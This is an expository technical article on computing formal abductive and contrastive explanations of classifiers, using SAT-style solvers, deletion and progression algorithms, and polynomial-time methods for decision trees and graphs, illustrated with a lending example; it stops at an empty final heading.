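# Computing formal explanations of classifiers with general solvers and with polynomial-time algorithms

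## What a formal explanation is and what must be computed

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. A bank's classifier might sort loan applications into "approve" and "reject". Explaining a decision usually means identifying the input features responsible for it. The best-known tools for this, LIME and SHAP, use sampling and approximation to estimate how much each feature matters, and they don't guarantee that the answer is right. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), a survey of the alternatives, mentions an explanation that fitted both an approved loan application and a declined one.

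A formal explanation is either a minimal set of features that provably guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take, or a minimal set of features that provably can be changed to overturn it. Finding one requires repeatedly checking whether fixing some features at their current values guarantees the decision. For some families of classifier, such as decision trees, a dedicated algorithm can do this check quickly. For others, such as random forests and neural networks, researchers translate the check into constraints and use a general-purpose solver.

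### Definitions

A classifier has a set of features F = {1, …, m}. Each feature i has a domain Dᵢ, the set of values it can take, such as yes or no, categories, or numbers. The feature space 𝔽 = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ contains every combination of these values. The classification function κ maps each point of 𝔽 to a class and must not be constant. An instance is a pair (v, c), where v = (v₁, …, vₘ) is a specific input and c = κ(v) is its class.

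A set of features X is a *weak abductive explanation* of the instance if

(∀x ∈ 𝔽) [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → κ(x) = c ]

The formula holds if every input that agrees with v on the features in X gets class c. The features outside X may take any value in their domains. Testing whether a given X satisfies the formula is called the *sufficiency check*. X is an *abductive explanation* if it passes this check and no proper subset of it does.

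The full set F always passes the test, because v is the only input that agrees with v on every feature. Removing features from F until no more can be removed without failing the test therefore always produces an abductive explanation. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove the same fact for Boolean classifiers by another argument.

A set of features Y is a *weak contrastive explanation* if

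(∃x ∈ 𝔽) [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) and κ(x) ≠ c ]

A set of features Y is a weak contrastive explanation if some input that differs from v only on features in Y gets another class. It is a *contrastive explanation* if, in addition, no proper subset of Y has this property. A set X passes the sufficiency check exactly when the features outside X do not form a weak contrastive explanation, so one procedure can check both conditions.

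Both properties are monotone, meaning that a set with the property keeps it when features are added. To confirm that a sufficient set of 20 features is minimal, it is therefore enough to try removing each feature in turn, which takes 20 checks instead of one for each of its roughly one million subsets. The procedure that finds an explanation by dropping features one at a time also depends on monotonicity. This is a reason to insist on a strict guarantee, since Marques-Silva (2026) points out in *Trustable Explainable AI* that monotonicity fails for probabilistic explanations, which accept a high chance of the same class.

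### A three-feature example

Suppose a lender approves an application if x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) holds, where x₁ stands for a steady income, x₂ for owning property and x₃ for having a guarantor. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The applicant has all three, so the instance is the point (1,1,1) with the class "approve". With three features, there are only eight sets of features to check.

| Features held at 1 | Free features | Approval guaranteed? | A refused input, if any |
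|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3 | no | (0,0,0) |
| 1 | 2, 3 | no | (1,0,0) |
| 2 | 1, 3 | no | (0,1,1) |
| 3 | 1, 2 | no | (0,1,1) |
| 1, 2 | 3 | yes | |
| 1, 3 | 2 | yes | |
| 2, 3 | 1 | no | (0,1,1) |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | yes | |

Three sets guarantee approval, but {1,2,3} is not minimal, so the abductive explanations are {1,2} and {1,3}. Income plus either property or a guarantor is enough. The contrastive explanations are the minimal sets of free features in the rows marked "no", which are {1} and {2,3}. The applicant would be refused after losing the income, or after losing both the property and the guarantor.

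The sets {1} and {2,3} also show the difference between minimal and smallest. Both are minimal, because neither can lose a feature, but only {1} is smallest. Abductive explanations vary in size as well. A decision often has many of them, and they are not always short. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives a toy university-admissions classifier in which an applicant with all four favourable features has one abductive explanation with two features and two with three. A more realistic example in the paper is a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from 16 votes. For one Republican, the paper reports 30 abductive explanations, and even the shortest needed nine of the votes.

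An explanation also applies to a single instance, not to the whole classifier. If the applicant has no guarantor, the instance is (1,1,0) and the only abductive explanation left is {1,2}.

A contrastive explanation guarantees that *some* change to its features alters the class, but not that every change does. Darwiche and Hirth give a classifier that outputs yes when z holds and x and y are equal. At (1,1,1), changing x or y alone flips the decision, but changing both leaves it the same. The free features range over their whole domains, including combinations that no real applicant could have. An abductive explanation may need extra features to rule out changes of class on these impossible inputs, which is why some researchers add constraints on which inputs count.

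### Hitting sets

A *hitting set* of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. It is minimal if none of its proper subsets is also a hitting set. In the lending example, the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2,3}. A set that hits both must contain 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {1,3}, which are exactly the abductive explanations. Conversely, a set that hits both {1,2} and {1,3} must contain either 1 or both 2 and 3, so the minimal hitting sets are the contrastive explanations {1} and {2,3}.

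Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this holds for every instance of every classifier that logic can represent. They derived it from Raymond Reiter's 1980s result on diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a short direct proof. If a set of features X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y, then fixing X leaves all of Y free, so the class can change and X is not sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, the features outside X form a weak contrastive explanation, which contains a minimal one that shares no feature with X. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, so the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets. The same argument works with the roles of sufficient sets and contrastive explanations exchanged.

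The practical value is that either collection, once complete, determines the other. Algorithms that list all explanations of a decision use this, because each explanation they find narrows down where the remaining ones can be. Two smaller facts follow directly:

- A feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one.
- A feature that appears in every abductive explanation, like the steady income above, is a contrastive explanation all by itself.

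### Two origins and several names

Two research groups developed abductive explanations independently. In mid-2018, Shih and colleagues were working on Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features and compare it with a threshold. They compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that gives the same answer as the classifier on every input, and extracted the explanations from the graph. They called these *PI-explanations*, after the prime implicants of Boolean logic. A prime implicant is a minimal combination of variable values that forces a function to be true, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 for the lender. A PI-explanation is a prime implicant that also matches the instance. The compilation takes the most computation, and Shih and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard (a term explained below) even for naive Bayes classifiers, which are very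 simple.

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018; presented at a conference in early 2019) encoded the classifier as a set of constraints instead of compiling it, and called a solver for each sufficiency check. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the class and the hypotheses are the feature values. The three researchers objected that a compiled classifier can be exponentially large and that the earlier method covered only Bayesian networks. Their approach works for any classifier that can be expressed in a solver's language, but the solver is not guaranteed to be fast.

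Marques-Silva (2024) treats the two definitions as equivalent in *Logic-Based Explainability* and prefers the one based on abduction because it extends more easily beyond Boolean classifiers.

The vocabulary is less settled. Darwiche and Hirth renamed PI-explanations *sufficient reasons*, so "abductive explanation", "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" normally mean the same thing. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) calls contrastive explanations *necessary reasons*, a phrase Darwiche and Hirth had used for something narrower. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "sufficient reason" for a set of feature values that leads to a *different* decision, which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning.

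### What the solvers decide

A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and decides whether any assignment of values makes it true. The formula is normally written as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables.

To check sufficiency this way, we write the opposite of what we hope to prove as clauses, so that any solution is a counterexample. For the lender, the opposite is a refusal, which takes two clauses, (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃). To check {1,2}, we add the clauses x₁ and x₂. Now (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) cannot hold, so the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that {1,2} guarantees approval. To check {1}, we add only x₁. The solver finds a solution with x₂ = x₃ = 0, which is the refused application (1,0,0), so {1} does not guarantee approval. The translation of the classifier and the question into clauses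 is called the *encoding*.

The other solver types extend this in different directions:

- **MaxSAT** solvers separate hard clauses, which must hold, from soft ones, and satisfy as many soft clauses as possible. If refusal is hard and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are soft, the best assignment is (0,1,1). It gives up only x₁, so {1} is a smallest contrastive explanation.
- **SMT** (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers also accept statements from a background theory, usually arithmetic. A condition such as "income minus debt exceeds 20,000" can stand in the formula as it is.
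- **MILP** (mixed-integer linear programming) solvers optimise a linear expression under linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. With 0/1 variables, refusal becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1, and setting x₁ = x₂ = 1 leaves no feasible point. Ignatiev and colleagues used MILP for neural networks, whose layers consist largely of weighted sums.

All four are exact: given enough time, they return the correct answer and not an estimate.

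### Easy and hard problems

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, which here is mainly the size of the classifier. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where every "no" answer has one.

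Deciding whether Y is a weak contrastive explanation is in NP, provided the classifier runs in polynomial time. The certificate is the changed input, which can be checked by running the classifier on it once. The sufficiency check is in coNP, because a "yes" is a claim about every possible input and a single counterexample disproves it.

The remaining two classes matter for minimal and smallest explanations. D^P contains problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question and require a "yes" to both. Deciding whether X is an *abductive explanation*, and not merely a weak one, is a D^P problem. For {1,2} in the lending example, the coNP part is that income and property guarantee approval. The NP part is that neither feature can be dropped, with (0,1,1) and (1,0,0) as the certificates. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᴾ, contains problems of the form "does a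 choice exist such that, for all inputs, something holds?" Deciding whether there is an abductive explanation with at most k features is one of these problems, and Ignatiev and colleagues point out that finding a smallest explanation is hard for this level in general. Finding a minimal explanation takes only one solver call per feature.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a random forest can ever output a given class, though for ordinary decision trees that question is in P.

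If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P equals NP, but an algorithm may still be fast on the inputs that arise in practice. SAT is the standard example. Marques-Silva wrote in 2022 that solvers routinely handled formulas with millions of variables. In *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment that compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. They conclude that better algorithms contributed more to the progress than better hardware, but warn that a solver may still fail to answer within a reasonable time.

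Marques-Silva claimed in a 2022 survey that problems that are intractable in theory are hardly ever intractable in practice. There is a lot of evidence for this in SAT solving generally, but it seems too optimistic for explanations. In 2026, Marques-Silva reported no observable improvement since the first experiments in 2019 in computing abductive explanations for neural networks that are guaranteed to hold over all of feature space.

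## Finding one explanation by dropping features one at a time

The usual way to find an abductive explanation is to start with every feature held at the instance's value and try to free the features one at a time. After each attempt, a sufficiency check determines whether the features still held guarantee the class. If they do, the feature stays free. If they don't, it goes back into the set. With a different check, the same procedure finds contrastive explanations. This is the *deletion loop*:

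```
Input: a starting set S that has property P, and an order for its features

W ← S
for each feature i in S, in the given order:
    if W \ {i} has property P:
        W ← W \ {i}
return W
```

For an abductive explanation, a set of features has property P if it passes the sufficiency check. For a contrastive explanation, a set W has property P if it is a weak contrastive explanation, meaning that freeing the features in W allows the classifier to predict another class. Both versions can start from the full set F, which always passes the sufficiency check and is a weak contrastive explanation because κ is not constant.

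Ignatiev and colleagues brought the loop to classifiers in 2018. John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks had already used it in 1991 to find small sets of contradictory constraints in linear programs, and Marques-Silva traces it back to Leslie Valiant in a 2022 survey.

### Why the loop is correct

The returned set W has property P, because the starting set has it and the loop removes a feature only if the remaining set still has P. We still need to show that W is minimal.

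No proper subset of the returned set W has the property. The loop kept each feature i in W because removing i from the current set, W′, left a set without the property. W′ contained W, so W \ {i} is a subset of W′ \ {i}, and by monotonicity it does not have the property either. Every proper subset of W lacks at least one feature i of W and is therefore contained in W \ {i}, so by monotonicity it does not have the property.

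Without monotonicity, the argument fails. Marques-Silva and Janota (2014), in *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I*, give "has an odd number of elements" as an example of a non-monotone property. Removing any one element from {1,2,3} leaves an even number, so the loop would return all three elements, even though the smaller set {1} also has the property.

The loop makes one check for each feature in the starting set, so starting from F takes m checks. It never has to recheck a feature it kept, because later removals only shrink the remaining set.

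### The approval example in two orders

In the lending example, the classifier approves if x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) holds, and the applicant is (1,1,1). The table shows the steps of the abductive loop for two feature orders.

| Order | Feature tried | Features still held | Approval guaranteed? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2, 3 | no: (0,1,1) | keep 1 |
| | 2 | 1, 3 | yes | drop 2 |
| | 3 | 1 | no: (1,0,0) | keep 3 |
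| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1, 2 | yes | drop 3 |
| | 2 | 1 | no: (1,0,0) | keep 2 |
| | 1 | 2 | no: (0,1,1) | keep 1 |

The order 1, 2, 3 gives {1,3} (income and a guarantor), while the order 3, 2, 1 gives {1,2} (income and property). Both are correct explanations of the same decision.

The loop drops a feature whenever the current set contains an explanation that doesn't need it, so it tends to drop features that come early in the order. A user who prefers to see property rather than a guarantor in the explanation can try dropping the guarantor first. The loop can return any abductive explanation X, given a suitable order. If the features outside X come first, the loop drops all of them and then has to keep all of X.

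The order also affects the size of the explanation. For contrastive explanations of the same approval, the order 3, 2, 1 gives {1}, but 1, 2, 3 gives the larger {2,3}. Trying to drop unimportant features first tends to give smaller explanations. *FAME* (2026) points out that this is circular, since choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which the explanation is supposed to reveal. Guaranteeing a smallest abductive explanation takes a different algorithm, which may need exponentially many solver calls.

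### The check as an unsatisfiability question

A solver checks sufficiency by looking for a counterexample. Marques-Silva's 2026 talk sets up the whole search for an explanation this way, with two groups of constraints:

- The **hard constraints** describe the classifier and require its class to differ from c.
- The **soft constraints** fix the features, with one constraint xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i.

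The hard and soft constraints together are unsatisfiable, because fixing every feature guarantees c. For the lender, the hard constraints are the clauses for a refusal, (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃). The soft constraints are x₁, x₂ and x₃.

A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* (MUS) is a set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones but has no proper subset that does. Here the MUSes are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. If a set of soft constraints contradicts the hard ones, no input with those feature values gets another class, so the MUSes are exactly the abductive explanations.

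A *minimal correction subset* (MCS) is a subset-minimal set of soft constraints whose removal makes the remaining constraints satisfiable. Removing a soft constraint lets a feature change, and a satisfying solution is an input with another class, so the MCSes are exactly the contrastive explanations. For the lender, these are {1} and {2,3}, because it is enough to remove either the constraint on x₁ or the constraints on both x₂ and x₃.

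The hard constraints depend on the class but not on the particular applicant. For an approved applicant without a guarantor, the third soft constraint becomes ¬x₃ and nothing else changes.

This equivalence matters because researchers had already put years of work into extracting MUSes. *Towards Efficient MUS Extraction*, by Belov, Lynce and Marques-Silva, lists product configuration and the verification of hardware and software among the applications. The algorithms also apply beyond SAT. *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae*, by Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov (2013), showed that finding an MUS, an MCS or a prime implicate is a search for a minimal set with some monotone property. An algorithm for one of these problems can therefore solve the others, whether a solver or a dedicated algorithm checks the property.

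### Making fewer checks

The simplest way to reduce the number of checks is to start from a smaller set of features. A loop that starts from 20 features makes 20 checks, even if the classifier has 1,000 features. Marques-Silva's 2022 survey suggests starting from the output of a heuristic explainer. One extra check determines whether that output is sufficient. If it is, the loop removes any redundant features. If it isn't, the heuristic explanation was wrong and needs more features before the loop can start. However, the loop can return only explanations contained in the starting set.

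The loop can also skip some checks if the solver returns more than "yes" or "no". When a formula is unsatisfiable, many SAT solvers can return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory. If the soft constraint for a held feature is not in the core, the loop can free that feature without another check. For example, if a solver receives all the constraints for the lender and returns a core of x₁, x₂ and (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), the loop can free feature 3 immediately. A core isn't always minimal, so the loop still has to test the remaining features.

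For contrastive explanations, counterexamples serve this purpose. When the loop tests whether freeing features 1 and 2 allows a refusal, the solver might return (0,1,1). This input differs from (1,1,1) only in feature 1, so the loop can drop feature 2 as well as feature 3.

A counterexample found while testing one feature can also show that another must stay in the abductive explanation. Suppose the remaining features are {1,2}, and the solver returns (1,0,0) when the loop tests whether feature 2 can be dropped. Changing feature 2 back to 1 and feature 1 to 0 gives (0,1,0), which the lender also refuses. Feature 1 is therefore necessary too, and showing this takes one run of the classifier and no solver call. The corresponding technique for formulas is called *model rotation*. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe model rotation and the use of cores as the most effective ways to reduce the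 number of calls in MUS extraction.

### Dropping many features at once

Testing features one at a time wastes checks if most of them are irrelevant, so several algorithms test groups of features instead. The following table gives the numbers of checks that Marques-Silva and colleagues report, where m is the initial number of features and k is the size of the largest explanation.

| Algorithm | Method | Checks in the worst case |
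|---|---|---|
| Deletion | tries to drop each feature in turn | O(m) |
| Insertion | adds features until the set is sufficient, to find one that must stay, then repeats | O(m) to O(mk), depending on the version |
| Dichotomic | uses binary search to find each feature that must stay | O(k log m) |
| QuickXplain | splits the features into halves recursively | O(k + k log(m/k)) |
| Progression | tries to drop groups of doubling size | O(k log(1 + m/k)) |

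*QuickXplain* (2004) splits the features into two halves. It holds the entire first half while it looks for a minimal set of features to keep from the second. Then it holds only that set while it minimises the first half. It splits each half again in the same way until single features remain. Before splitting a group, it checks whether the features held outside the group already guarantee the class, and discards the entire group if they do.

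For the lender, QuickXplain first splits the features into {1} and {2,3}. Holding {1} does not guarantee approval, so it splits {2,3}. Holding {1,2} guarantees approval, so it discards 3. It keeps 2 without a further check, because it has already found that {1} alone is not enough. It then checks {2}, which is not enough either, so it keeps 1 too. The result is {1,2} after three checks. With only three features, QuickXplain saves no checks over deletion.

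*Progression*, which Marques-Silva and colleagues introduced in 2013, tries to drop one feature, then the next two, then the next four, and so on. When it can't drop a whole group, it uses binary search to find the first feature in the group that must stay. It keeps that feature, drops the ones before it in the group, and goes back to groups of one. It returns the same explanation as the deletion loop if both process the features in the same order.

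Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features and the only explanation consists of features 100, 200, and so on up to 1,000. Progression drops groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 features, which removes the first 63. It cannot drop the next group, features 64 to 127, because that group contains feature 100, and it needs six more checks to locate that feature. Progression therefore uses 13 checks for each feature in the explanation, or 130 in total, compared with 1,000 for deletion.

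The advantage of testing groups disappears if nearly every feature is needed. Progression then makes about as many checks as deletion, and QuickXplain makes about twice as many. This happened in the 2013 experiments on formulas from the MUS track of the 2011 SAT Competition. Unsatisfiable cores had already removed most of the irrelevant clauses, so most of the clauses left to test belonged to the MUS. QuickXplain performed significantly worse than most of the other algorithms despite its good worst-case bound, while progression beat the best deletion-based method overall. This ranking may not carry over to classifiers. Testing groups is much better suited to an image classifier with hundreds of irrelevant pixels.

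*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a similar halving method for neural networks, with guarantees that covered only inputs within a stated distance of the instance. Together, halving and a better order for testing the rival classes reduced the time per explanation by 90% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Running checks in parallel is harder because each check in the deletion loop depends on earlier results, but *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) does it for groups of pixels.

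In theory, contrastive explanations need far fewer solver calls. Marques-Silva and Janota (2014), in *On the Query Complexity of Selecting Few Minimal Sets*, proved that a number of calls logarithmic in the number of features is enough if the solver returns a solution whenever one exists. Each call checks whether the class can change while at least j features keep their values, and a binary search finds the largest possible j. For 1,000 features, this takes about 10 calls. The features that change in the solution for the largest j form a smallest contrastive explanation. However, each call involves a count over all the features, which can make it much harder than an ordinary check.

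No comparable result exists for abductive explanations in general. As of 2014, the exact number of solver calls needed to find an MUS had been an open question for about two decades. Marques-Silva and Janota thought it very unlikely that a logarithmic number of calls would be enough with a solver that returns only "yes" or "no".

### Making each check cheaper

The encoding of the classifier stays the same throughout the loop, and only the set of held features changes. An *incremental* solver can therefore load the hard constraints once and treat the held features as temporary assumptions. Whatever it derives from the hard constraints during one check remains true in the next, so it can reuse those results. In a 2026 talk, Marques-Silva describes incremental MaxSAT solving as instrumental in explaining classifiers that combine many models.

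With more than two classes, a single sufficiency check may require a separate solver call for each class other than the predicted one. Wu and colleagues start with the class that the network ranks second. If the decision can change, it usually changes to one of the next few classes in the ranking, and the first counterexample ends the check. This order does not help when the held features are sufficient, because the solver must then rule out every other class.

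A solver may also run out of time. Wu and colleagues treat this as a failed check and keep the feature. The final set still guarantees the class, but it may not be minimal, because the loop may have kept a feature it could have dropped.

### From checking to explaining

The loop runs the sufficiency check at most m times and does little other computation. If an algorithm can answer the check in polynomial time, the loop therefore finds an abductive explanation in polynomial time. The same holds for contrastive explanations, because their check is the same question with the answer reversed.

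*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives a simple example, in which an explanation's guarantee covers only the inputs in a dataset. To check a set of features, an algorithm searches the dataset for a row that agrees with the instance on those features but has a different class. With r rows and m features, this takes O(rm) time, so finding a minimal explanation takes O(rm²).

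If the check is hard, as it is for random forests and neural networks, the loop still makes at most m calls, but each call may take exponential time. In 2024, Marques-Silva compared the problem for neural networks with deciding adversarial robustness, that is, whether a small change to the input can change the class. Finding an explanation that holds within a given distance of the instance is as hard as deciding robustness, up to a factor for the number of features.

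## Decision trees, decision graphs and logical circuits

A decision tree tests one feature at each node and follows the branch for that feature's value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. The tests on the path from the root to a leaf guarantee the class, because every input that passes them reaches the same leaf. Many researchers therefore consider trees interpretable without further work. However, a path is often far from minimal. The sufficiency check on a tree takes polynomial time, so the deletion loop can shorten the path quickly.

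### Redundant tests on a path

The following tree comes from Marques-Silva's 2022 survey. A program that searches for small, accurate trees learned it from tic-tac-toe boards. Each feature is 1 if a particular square holds an x.

```
x1 = 1: class 1
x1 = 0:
    x2 = 0:
        x3 = 0: class 0
        x3 = 1:
            x4 = 1: class 1
            x4 = 0:
                x5 = 0: class 0
                x5 = 1: class 1
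    x2 = 1:
        x4 = 1: class 1
        x4 = 0:
            x5 = 0: class 0
            x5 = 1: class 1
```

The tree assigns class 1 to the input (0,0,1,0,1) after testing all five features, but x₃ = 1 and x₅ = 1 are enough to guarantee that class. Of the three paths to class 0, one requires x₃ = 0 and the other two require x₅ = 0. The abductive explanation is therefore {3,5}, and the other three tests on the path are redundant. Six of the tree's eight paths contain at least one redundant test.

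A path in a decision tree can contain arbitrarily many tests that aren't needed to explain the prediction. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* with a classifier that outputs 1 if at least one of m Boolean features is 1. Whichever feature the root tests, the value 1 settles the class, and the value 0 leaves the same problem with one fewer feature. Every tree for this function is therefore a single chain of m tests, unless it makes pointless tests. An input whose last tested feature is 1 and whose other features are 0 follows a path with m tests, although the last feature alone guarantees the class. A better learning algorithm can't avoid this redundancy, because it comes from the function itself.

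Redundancy is also common in practice. On public datasets, Izza and colleagues found that an average of 32% of paths were redundant in trees from IAI, a program designed to learn interpretable trees, and 47% in trees from another program, ITI. All 24 example trees they list from textbooks and papers also have a redundant path. In an extreme case, a path of length 40 in a deep tree for a thyroid dataset had abductive explanations of five or six features. Part of that reduction comes from removing repeated tests of the same feature, since the dataset has only 21 features.

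Redundant tests can hide a serious flaw in a decision tree. Marques-Silva describes a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal meningitis. One path to a positive diagnosis tests the patient's age and place of residence along with symptoms such as a stiff neck and vomiting. An abductive explanation of that diagnosis contains only the facts that the patient is over five and lives in a rural area. The tree would therefore diagnose meningitis in every such patient, even those without symptoms, which is hard to notice from the path.

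### Blocking the paths to other classes

To find an abductive explanation, we can look at the paths that the instance did *not* follow. For each path to another class, we list the features whose values in the instance fail a test on that path. This is the path's *blocking set*. For the input (0,0,1,0,1), there are three:

| Path to class 0 | Blocking set |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | {3} |
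| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0, x₅ = 0 | {5} |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₄ = 0, x₅ = 0 | {2, 5} |

An input can follow that path if and only if we leave every feature in its blocking set free. The free features can then take the values the path requires, and the fixed features already pass their tests. A set of fixed features is therefore sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every blocking set, so the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the blocking sets.

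Finding one minimal hitting set is easy. We start with all the features in the blocking sets, here {2,3,5}, and drop features as long as the rest still hit every set. We can drop feature 2, because {3,5} still hits all three sets. We must keep features 3 and 5, because each is the only member of some blocking set. Finding a *smallest* hitting set is NP-hard, and so is finding a smallest abductive explanation of a tree.

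The same table gives the contrastive explanations. Freeing a set of features can change the class exactly when the set contains a blocking set. The contrastive explanations are therefore the blocking sets that don't contain a smaller one. Here {2,5} contains {5}, so only {3} and {5} are contrastive explanations.

Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* that each path contributes at most one contrastive explanation, so a tree never has more of them than it has leaves, and an algorithm can list them all in polynomial time. Looking through the list is also a quick way to find out whether a feature, such as an applicant's gender, plays any role in a decision, because any feature that does must appear in some contrastive explanation. In the example, features 1, 2 and 4 appear in no explanation.

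There can be exponentially more abductive explanations than contrastive ones. However, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, so once the contrastive explanations are known, an algorithm by Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan can list the abductive ones. Its running time is quasi-polynomial in the combined size of the two lists, which is only slightly worse than polynomial.

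An explanation may use features that the instance's path never tests. The input (0,1,1,1,1) reaches class 1 after tests on features 1, 2 and 4. Its blocking sets are {2,3}, {2,4,5} and {4,5}, so it has four abductive explanations: {2,4}, {2,5}, {3,4} and {3,5}. Only {2,4} consists entirely of features tested on the path. Izza and colleagues prefer such explanations because they apply to every input that follows the path. They can also use the path's conditions, such as "age over 55", where an ordinary abductive explanation would fix the age at 61.

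Writing out every path can take space quadratic in the size of the tree. The deletion loop avoids this by searching the tree directly. At each node, the search follows the branch that matches the instance, and if the feature tested there is free, it follows the other branches too. The held features are sufficient if the search never reaches a leaf with a different class. Each search takes time linear in the size of the tree, and the loop runs one search per feature. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) used the same idea in an early test for redundant features on a path.

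### The Horn-clause version

The search can also be written as a logical formula. A *Horn clause* is a clause with at most one variable that isn't negated, so it works like a rule that if certain variables are true, another must be true. Horn formulas are much easier to solve than general SAT. A solver starts from the known facts and applies the rules until it finds a contradiction or has nothing left to derive, which takes linear time.

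The encoding by Izza and colleagues has a variable uᵢ for each feature, which is true if feature i is free, and a variable for each node. In effect, the node variables record which nodes an input could reach:

- The root is reachable.
- If a node is reachable, so is the child whose branch matches the instance.
- If a node is reachable and the feature it tests is free, its other children are reachable too.
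- No leaf with another class is reachable.

These are the hard constraints. The soft constraints are u₁ to u₅, which are all satisfied if every feature is free. For the input (0,0,1,0,1), the rules lead from the root to the node that tests x₃. If u₃ is true, the leaf with x₃ = 0 becomes reachable, which contradicts the last rule. Feature 3 must therefore be held, and so must feature 5, for the same reason further down the tree. The variables u₁, u₂ and u₄ can be true together.

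The explanation {3,5} is a minimal correction subset here because the soft constraints require features to be free instead of fixed. In the general formulation, explanations are minimal unsatisfiable subsets.

The Horn version has practical advantages over the direct search, though it doesn't solve a harder problem. The formula grows only linearly with the tree, and existing programs for finding minimal correction subsets can process it. A user can also add rules that exclude impossible inputs, and finding an explanation still takes polynomial time if these rules are Horn clauses. A MaxSAT solver can use the same formula to find a smallest explanation, although that problem is NP-hard.

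### Decision graphs

A *decision graph* is like a decision tree, except that several branches can lead to the same node, which can make it much smaller. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if an odd number of its 30 Boolean features are 1. A tree needs over a billion leaves, because the class depends on every feature. A graph needs only one node for the first feature and two for each of the others, one for when the number of 1s so far is odd and one for when it is even. This makes 59 nodes, plus two leaves.

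That graph still has over a billion paths, so listing blocking sets would be impractical. Searching from the root still works because it visits each node only once. Huang and colleagues first simplify the decision graph into an *explanation graph*. They label each edge 1 if it matches the instance and 0 if it doesn't, and label each leaf 1 if it has the predicted class and 0 otherwise. After that, the original values and classes no longer matter, so the same algorithm handles Boolean, categorical and numerical features and any number of classes. The sufficiency check searches for a leaf labelled 0 along edges that are labelled 1 or belong to free features, which takes time linear in the size of the graph.

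The method assumes that at least one input can follow each path. A badly built graph might test whether x is below 5 and later, on the same path, whether x is above 8. If x is free, the search follows both branches of each test and reaches a leaf that no input can reach. The loop would then keep features it could have dropped, so the result would still guarantee the class but might not be minimal. Huang and colleagues cite a published decision tree with such a path.

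A decision graph can have far more paths than nodes, so the argument that limits the number of contrastive explanations for trees does not apply to graphs. Deciding whether a feature appears in at least one explanation takes polynomial time for trees, but for explanation graphs in general, Huang and colleagues show only that the problem is in NP.

### Trees that test several features at once

In a *multivariate* tree, a single node can test several features, for example whether income − debt > 20,000. Blocking sets don't work here, because conditions that are possible separately may be impossible together. Suppose a path to "reject" requires this condition at one node and savings + debt > 15,000 at another. We fix an applicant's income at 30,000 and savings at 0, and let the debt vary. Either condition can then be met alone, but no debt satisfies both, because the first requires a debt below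 10,000 and the second requires one above 15,000.

The check must therefore determine, for each path to another class, whether some input has the held values and satisfies every condition on the path. How hard this is depends on the conditions. If the features are real numbers and the conditions are linear inequalities, as in this example, each path gives a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the features are Boolean and each node tests at most two of them, each path gives a SAT problem with at most two variables per clause, which can also be solved in polynomial time.

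The problem becomes hard when each node can test three Boolean features. A chain of nodes can then test the clauses of a SAT formula one after another, and an input reaches the end of the chain exactly when it satisfies every clause. Finding such an input is NP-hard. Marques-Silva points out that a single node could test the entire formula if there were no limit on the conditions. Carbonnel, Cooper and Marques-Silva studied tractable multivariate trees in 2023.

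### Circuits that make the check easy

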